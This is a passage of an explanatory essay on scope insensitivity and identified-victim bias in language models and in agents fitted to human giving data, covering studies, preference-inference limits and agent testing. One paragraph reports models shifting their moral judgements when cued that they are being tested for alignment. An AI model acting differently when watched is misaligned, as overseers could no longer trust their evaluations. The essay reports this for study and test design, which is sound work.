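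A pass requires only that the value doesn't fall. The next table gives separate estimates from a fitted curve, for raising water quality by one level on a six-level scale, at an income of $75,000:

| | Local watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 |
| People in the original survey | $316 | $300 |

For one improvement, both models' willingness to pay is about 27% higher for a region 25 times as large, which means it scales with size to the power of roughly 0.07. For the other two improvements, Sonnet 5's fitted estimates are slightly lower for the region than for the smaller area, though chance could explain this. The human averages are slightly lower for the region in all three cases, but the comparison is approximate because people's own watersheds varied in size.

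A weak response to scope may be good advice here. A household could get most of its benefit from clean water nearby, so it may gain little from adding distant rivers. The survey tests whether a model gives coherent advice about a household's interests, but an aid agency would want to know how the model values help for strangers.

The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When asked for the highest tax worth paying, Haiku 4.5 typically gave a figure between $575 and $1,650, even though it had voted yes at $3,000. Its figures were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first. Alexander and Kling did not reverse the order of the yes and no options, so a tendency to vote yes could also explain why some models' votes did not change with the price.

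### Choosing the larger group

Two numbers are easier to compare when they appear in the same question. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked dozens of models whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. In half of the 640 dilemmas, the choice was between saving one person and saving two or five.

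The models saved the larger group 64% of the time when they decided first and explained afterwards, and 79% of the time when they reasoned first. Models trained to reason at length saved it even more often. For example, LLaMA 3.1 8B saved the larger group in 58% of cases, and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason did so in 87%. For the 70B model, the figures were 74% and 99%.

Step-by-step reasoning therefore shifted choices toward the larger group in the car dilemmas, but toward the identified child in Raiyan's experiment. Reasoning may increase the influence of whatever is easiest to discuss in the prompt. The car dilemmas contain two numbers and a few labels, such as "doctor" or "criminal", whereas the appeals about Rokia contain a story.

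Samway and colleagues also compared 16 models before and after a form of training on preferred answers. The share of decisions that saved the larger group rose or stayed the same in 15 of them. This is another reason to doubt that training on preferred answers generally makes models favour smaller groups.

However, choosing five people over one is an easy test, since even an agent with an exponent of 0.3 would always pass it. The mix of characters also makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that spares one doctor instead of five criminals may be responding to who the people are.

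*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond to numbers over a wider range. It tested six models that can read images: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLaMA 3.2 90B, LLaVA-v1.6 34B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. In each dilemma, the model could act to save some people, but others would die as a result. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ran from 1:10 to 10:1.

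With text alone, LLaMA 3.2 90B acted about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. When the same dilemma was presented as a picture with the text inside it, the model acted 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. Several other models also became less sensitive to the numbers, though the larger Qwen model lost less sensitivity than the smaller one. LLaVA rarely acted when given text but almost always acted when given the picture, whatever the ratio.

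The models read the words in the pictures with over 95% accuracy, so poor reading doesn't explain the change. Extra detail doesn't explain it well either. When the models first described the picture and then decided from the description, most of them responded to the ratio much as they did with plain text.

Yang and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people. The result resembles Hsee and Rottenstreich's panda experiment, where photographs weakened the response to numbers, but the cause may be different. A model may be less able to use a number it reads in an image, even if it can copy the number correctly. The dilemmas also involve killing, so a model that refuses to act at any ratio may be following a rule against killing.

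### Recognising the experiment

Raiyan's appeals reuse much of the wording of the original Rokia letters, which psychologists have discussed for almost 20 years. A model trained on those discussions may recognise the experiment and either reproduce its famous result or avoid it because the result is called a bias. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of their survey's water-quality scale so that models would be less likely to recognise the survey, but they accept that a model might still do so.

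Models can also change their answers when a prompt suggests they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) compared how 20 models judged military decisions with and without a cue that their values were being tested. With the cue, 12 models gave relatively more weight to civilian victims and eight gave less, although many of these changes were too small to be certain. Claude Sonnet 5 had one of the largest increases. A model may therefore weigh victims differently in a test than in ordinary use.

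The format of a question can reverse which people a model favours. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge requests for help with rent, medical bills and education costs. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared requests side by side. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, models usually split the money equally. The racial gaps were three to four times larger when the requests also differed in other ways, which made the purpose of the test less obvious.

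Whether a language model shows these human patterns depends on the model and how someone asks the question. Many models show scope insensitivity when they judge one case at a time, but it often weakens when they can compare numbers directly. Some models prefer the identified victim, while others show the reverse preference. The studies that include newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did not repeat the Rokia comparison, so an aid agency can't infer from Raiyan's early 2026 results whether those models would favour a named child.

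## Can the distortions be removed from a fitted agent?

Designers have to decide which part of people's behaviour is a distortion before they can remove it from an agent, and they can't tell from people's choices alone.

### One set of gifts, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two parts. The reward function is what a person wants. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias. An observer sees only the actions. Ana and Tom, the imaginary donors whose payments were identical on average, differed in both parts:

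- Ana values helping *n* people at $10 × √*n* and reads *n* correctly.
- Tom values it at $1 × *n* but typically reads *n* as 10 × √*n*.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the ambiguity goes much further, because for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Each donor could care nothing for strangers and write these cheques out of habit, or could hate helping and always do the opposite of what they want.

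More observations don't solve this, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Experiments can distinguish Ana from Tom, for example by changing the numbers they expect to see, but only if we assume that this changes how Tom reads numbers and not what he values. This assumption is sensible, but we can't prove it from Tom's choices.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. "The donor wants to give exactly these amounts" adds almost nothing to a list of the gifts, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. An account with realistic biases has to specify how strong each one is and when it operates, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give only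 an informal argument for this last step. If they are right, a program that selects the simplest fit will tend to produce a model in which donors want to respond weakly to numbers.

Designers therefore need assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, since observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, because they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that donors don't secretly hate the people they help, but more would object to assuming that donors would count everyone equally if they understood the numbers.

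Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for people who learn from experience in *From Observation to Intervention*. Suppose a donor overlooks half of all successes when choosing between two projects, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. This donor will choose exactly like an attentive donor whose projects succeed 40% and 20% of the time, if both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. Anyone who sees only their choices can only guess which donor is which.

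Biechy and colleagues show that deliberately making a project fail can reveal confirmation bias, because a biased person explains the failures away and sticks with the project. The same test wouldn't reveal a donor who overlooks successes, because that donor notices failures as well as a donor who doesn't overlook them. Designers who know what each gift achieved can avoid this confusion, but many donation records don't include this information.

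### Modelling the error

One remedy is to include the bias in the model and infer it together with the person's values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people walking to a place to eat. In one example, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The paper's model allows for the temptation of a nearby treat, and gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

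That figure rises if the model treats random mistakes as less likely, so it depends partly on the designers' assumptions. Evans and colleagues also showed similar walks to 120 people, who rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This is evidence that the model's reasoning resembles people's, though people can also be wrong about what someone wants.

A model of giving would need a term for misreading numbers. If the observed exponent is *a* × *c*, where *a* reflects concern and *c* reflects noise, then the officials' exponent of 0.33 could mean that *a* is 0.33 and there is no noise (*c* = 1), or that *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.33. The officials' unaided answers fit both, so the estimate of *a* depends on the *c* that designers choose.

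Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated agents that collected rewards on a grid, some short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. They trained a neural network to model how the agents turned rewards into moves, then used it to infer unknown rewards. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards.

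| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that agents choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assume that agents choose well but make random errors | 80% |
| Learn the bias from tasks where the rewards are known | 90% |
| Learn the bias, starting from near-perfect choice | 86% |
| Learn the bias with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Learning the bias worked better than either standard assumption, but the neural network was imprecise. For an agent with no bias, exact calculation recovered 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. The test used simple grids and simulated agents, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on donors.

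Known rewards would still help researchers study giving. For example, researchers could measure *c* by paying participants in proportion to the total benefit to recipients. If the exponent were 0.5 in the paid task and 0.3 when the same people judged charity appeals, their concern would have an exponent of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

This works only if people misread numbers in the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption and call it strong, because people may have different habits in different tasks. If *c* was really 0.4 for the appeals, then *a* is 0.75, and helping 1,000 people should count as much as helping 178 people one at a time, not 63. This modest error in the human model would make the agent undervalue the larger group by almost two-thirds.

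Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this kind of sensitivity in general. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the values is at most proportional to the error in the model. Better models of donors should therefore usually produce better estimates of what donors value.

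A known bias can help designers infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a traveller near a dangerous hole. A rational traveller moves away from the hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the route doesn't show which one they want. An optimistic traveller takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### Collecting different choices

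Designers can also try to reduce the error before fitting a model, for example by using Toma and Bell's side-by-side format, which raised the officials' exponent to 0.59. For an aid agent, the choices should vary the number of people helped independently of the number in need, the cost and the amount of personal detail. Otherwise, designers can't tell which of these factors influenced people's choices.

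Even then, one exponent may not be enough. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a blog post about the same experiment, reports that the officials' unaided exponent was 0.59 for how long a programme's effects lasted and 0.24 for how many people it reached. They would pay nearly four times as much for effects that lasted ten times as long, but less than twice as much to reach ten times as many people, although both changes raise total impact tenfold. An agent fitted to these answers would favour long-lasting help for a few people over shorter help for many.

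Better data can also reduce the total amount of help, since Toma and Bell's decision aids mainly lowered offers for weak programmes. An agent that used these judgements to set its own budget would cut the weak programmes and leave the money unspent. An agency can avoid this by fixing the budget separately and using the model only to divide it.

Designers could also correct the same error twice. Suppose the side-by-side format has already removed most of the noise, but they still divide 0.59 by a *c* of 0.5 that was measured in people judging one programme at a time. They would get an exponent of 1.18. An agent with that exponent would value helping 1,000 people in one group about 3.5 times as much as helping the same people one by one, and it would give up certain help for a small chance of helping a larger group.

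If collecting new choices is too expensive, designers can give less weight to suspicious ones. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two answers. Each choice then gets the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (*t* − *D*)))

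Here *t* is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. With *t* at 0.5 and *k* at 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

A test of the method used questions with known correct answers and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on the biased choices lowered that to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. The gain depended heavily on whether the judge could detect the bias. Accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training for the 21 kinds of bias it detected most reliably, but the difference was at most one point for the four it could barely detect.

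Horter and colleagues mention scope insensitivity as a bias that can distort people's choices, but there is no agreed correct answer to how much someone should give a stranger. If the judge flags every choice that favours one named child over a hundred strangers, the agent will learn to favour the strangers from the judge's standard rather than from anything the raters revealed. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's explicit feedback.

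Removing unreliable raters can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from data of the kind used to train chatbots, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter could still fail to correct a weak response to numbers, because it would keep raters who respond weakly but consistently.

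### Setting terms by hand

A more direct method is to fit a model of what people do and then change the terms that the agent should not copy. Designers might set the sensitivity exponent to 1 and the extra weight for identified people to 0. Nowak's clean mode removes favouritism towards particular groups in this way.

Changing an exponent is harder than it sounds because the designers also have to decide what to keep, as the bird survey shows. The first row of this table gives the average offers, and the other rows show three ways of setting the exponent to 1.

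| Version | Value of saving 2,000 birds | Value of saving 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|
| Average offers | $80 | $88 |
| Keep the fitted value of one bird ($68) | $136,000 | $13.6 million |
| Keep the offer for 2,000 birds | $80 | $8,000 |
| Keep the offer for 200,000 birds | $0.88 | $88 |

In all three corrected versions, the value of birds is proportional to their number, but the amount worth spending on them differs enormously. Under the last version, almost no small programme would be worth funding. An agency that only needs to divide a fixed budget between bird programmes can ignore this problem, because all three versions produce the same ranking. An agent that decides whether to spend money at all needs a separate estimate of what one bird, or one person, is worth.

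The exponent must also apply to the number of people a donation helps. If the records contain only the size of each crisis, setting the exponent to 1 makes matters worse, because the agent would value feeding one child in a famine of a million people a thousand times as much as feeding one child in a famine of a thousand.

Designers should include a term for identification while fitting the model, even if they intend to set it to zero later. If they leave it out, the fit may assign its effect to something that usually accompanies a name and photograph, such as a longer case file. The agent would then go on favouring identified people without any obvious weight to remove. Correcting the exponent also makes any remaining preference less harmful. If identification doubles a person's weight, one identified person counts as much as about ten strangers at an exponent of 0.3, but only two at an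 exponent of 1.

Setting the weight on identifiability to zero can also discard useful information. An identified family may be one that the agency has already promised to help, or one whose need a caseworker has confirmed. The agent should still take promises and evidence into account, so the records need separate fields for them.

The data can't justify any of these settings, so someone has to defend them on ethical grounds. An exponent of 1 is easiest to defend when an agency is dividing a fixed budget between people who face the same loss and would benefit equally. It is more controversial when the agent must choose between rescuing one person in certain danger and slightly reducing the risk to many. Frick would often choose the rescue, and designers who only maximise the expected number of lives saved reject that view, even if unintentionally.

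Whoever is responsible for the aid should therefore make the choice, with advice from the people it affects, and not leave it solely to the engineer who fits the model. Publishing the settings would let others object to them.

### Testing the finished agent

An agent can still behave badly after a sensible correction, so an agency should test its decisions as well as its formula. This set of tests suits an agent meant to count everyone equally:

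| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Number helped: 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 | Benefit to each person | The highest acceptable cost rises tenfold at each step |
| Crisis size | Number in need | Number helped and benefit | No change |
| Regrouping | The same people in one file, two or ten | Needs and total cost | The same people get the same help |
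| Name removal | A case number replaces the name and photograph | Age, need, cost and evidence | No change |
| Format | Cases appear alone or side by side | The cases themselves | The same value for each case |
| Total help | Original or corrected agent | Budget and cases | The corrected agent does at least as much good |

An agent with an exponent of 0.3 would clearly fail the scope test, because the cost it accepts would only double at each step. It might pass an economist's usual scope test, since the value it assigns still rises with the number of people. The agency should therefore report the size of the response, not just whether the agent passes.

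If the agency deliberately departs from equal counting, it should change the expected results before running the tests. For example, an agency that accepts Frick's view might expect the agent to give some priority to people with a better chance of being saved. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to excuse an unexpected bias later.

Testers can show a program both versions of an appeal and clear its memory in between, which they can't do with people. This keeps one answer from affecting the other. For language models, they should use many wordings and realistic case files. They should also repeat the tests with the exact instructions the agency will use, because prompts that ask about lives saved per dollar can change the answers.

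Some existing benchmarks cover part of this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) introduced ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), which tests how language models reason about animal welfare. Another language model judges each answer on up to 13 dimensions. One of them, "scope sensitivity", measures whether an answer prioritizes severe harm over minor harm, and harm to many animals over harm to fewer.

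ANIMA therefore does score sensitivity to numbers, but it combines numbers with severity, so a low score doesn't show which of them a model neglected. The documentation, Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, gives these results for an earlier version of the questions:

| Model | Scope sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.64 | 0.68 |
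| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.78 |

All four models scored lower on scope sensitivity than overall. In one place the documentation defines 0 as a pass, but elsewhere it treats high scores as good, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh do. An answer passes if it gives priority to larger numbers of animals, even if it treats a thousand hens as only slightly more important than ten. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that nobody has yet checked the judge's scores against those of human experts.

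Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote a different test that is also called ANIMA. Its 50 two-choice questions measure whether a model prefers a pro-animal conclusion. Two small models with no special training preferred it on 48 of them, which shows a favourable attitude to animals but not whether the models respond to the number of animals.

ANIMA also scores only what models write. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier animal-welfare benchmarks generally have this limitation and don't measure whether a model with tools acts on its stated concern. An aid agent might likewise explain that a thousand people matter more than one and then approve the application with the photograph, so the agency needs to check the agent's actual allocations.

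Further training may also weaken a correction. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that encouraged compassion for animals, and it scored 77% on ANIMA. A version trained on questions and answers scored 40%, though it had seen far less text. After further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, both scored roughly 52%. A correction for scope insensitivity could fade in the same way, so the agency should repeat the tests whenever the developer retrains the model.
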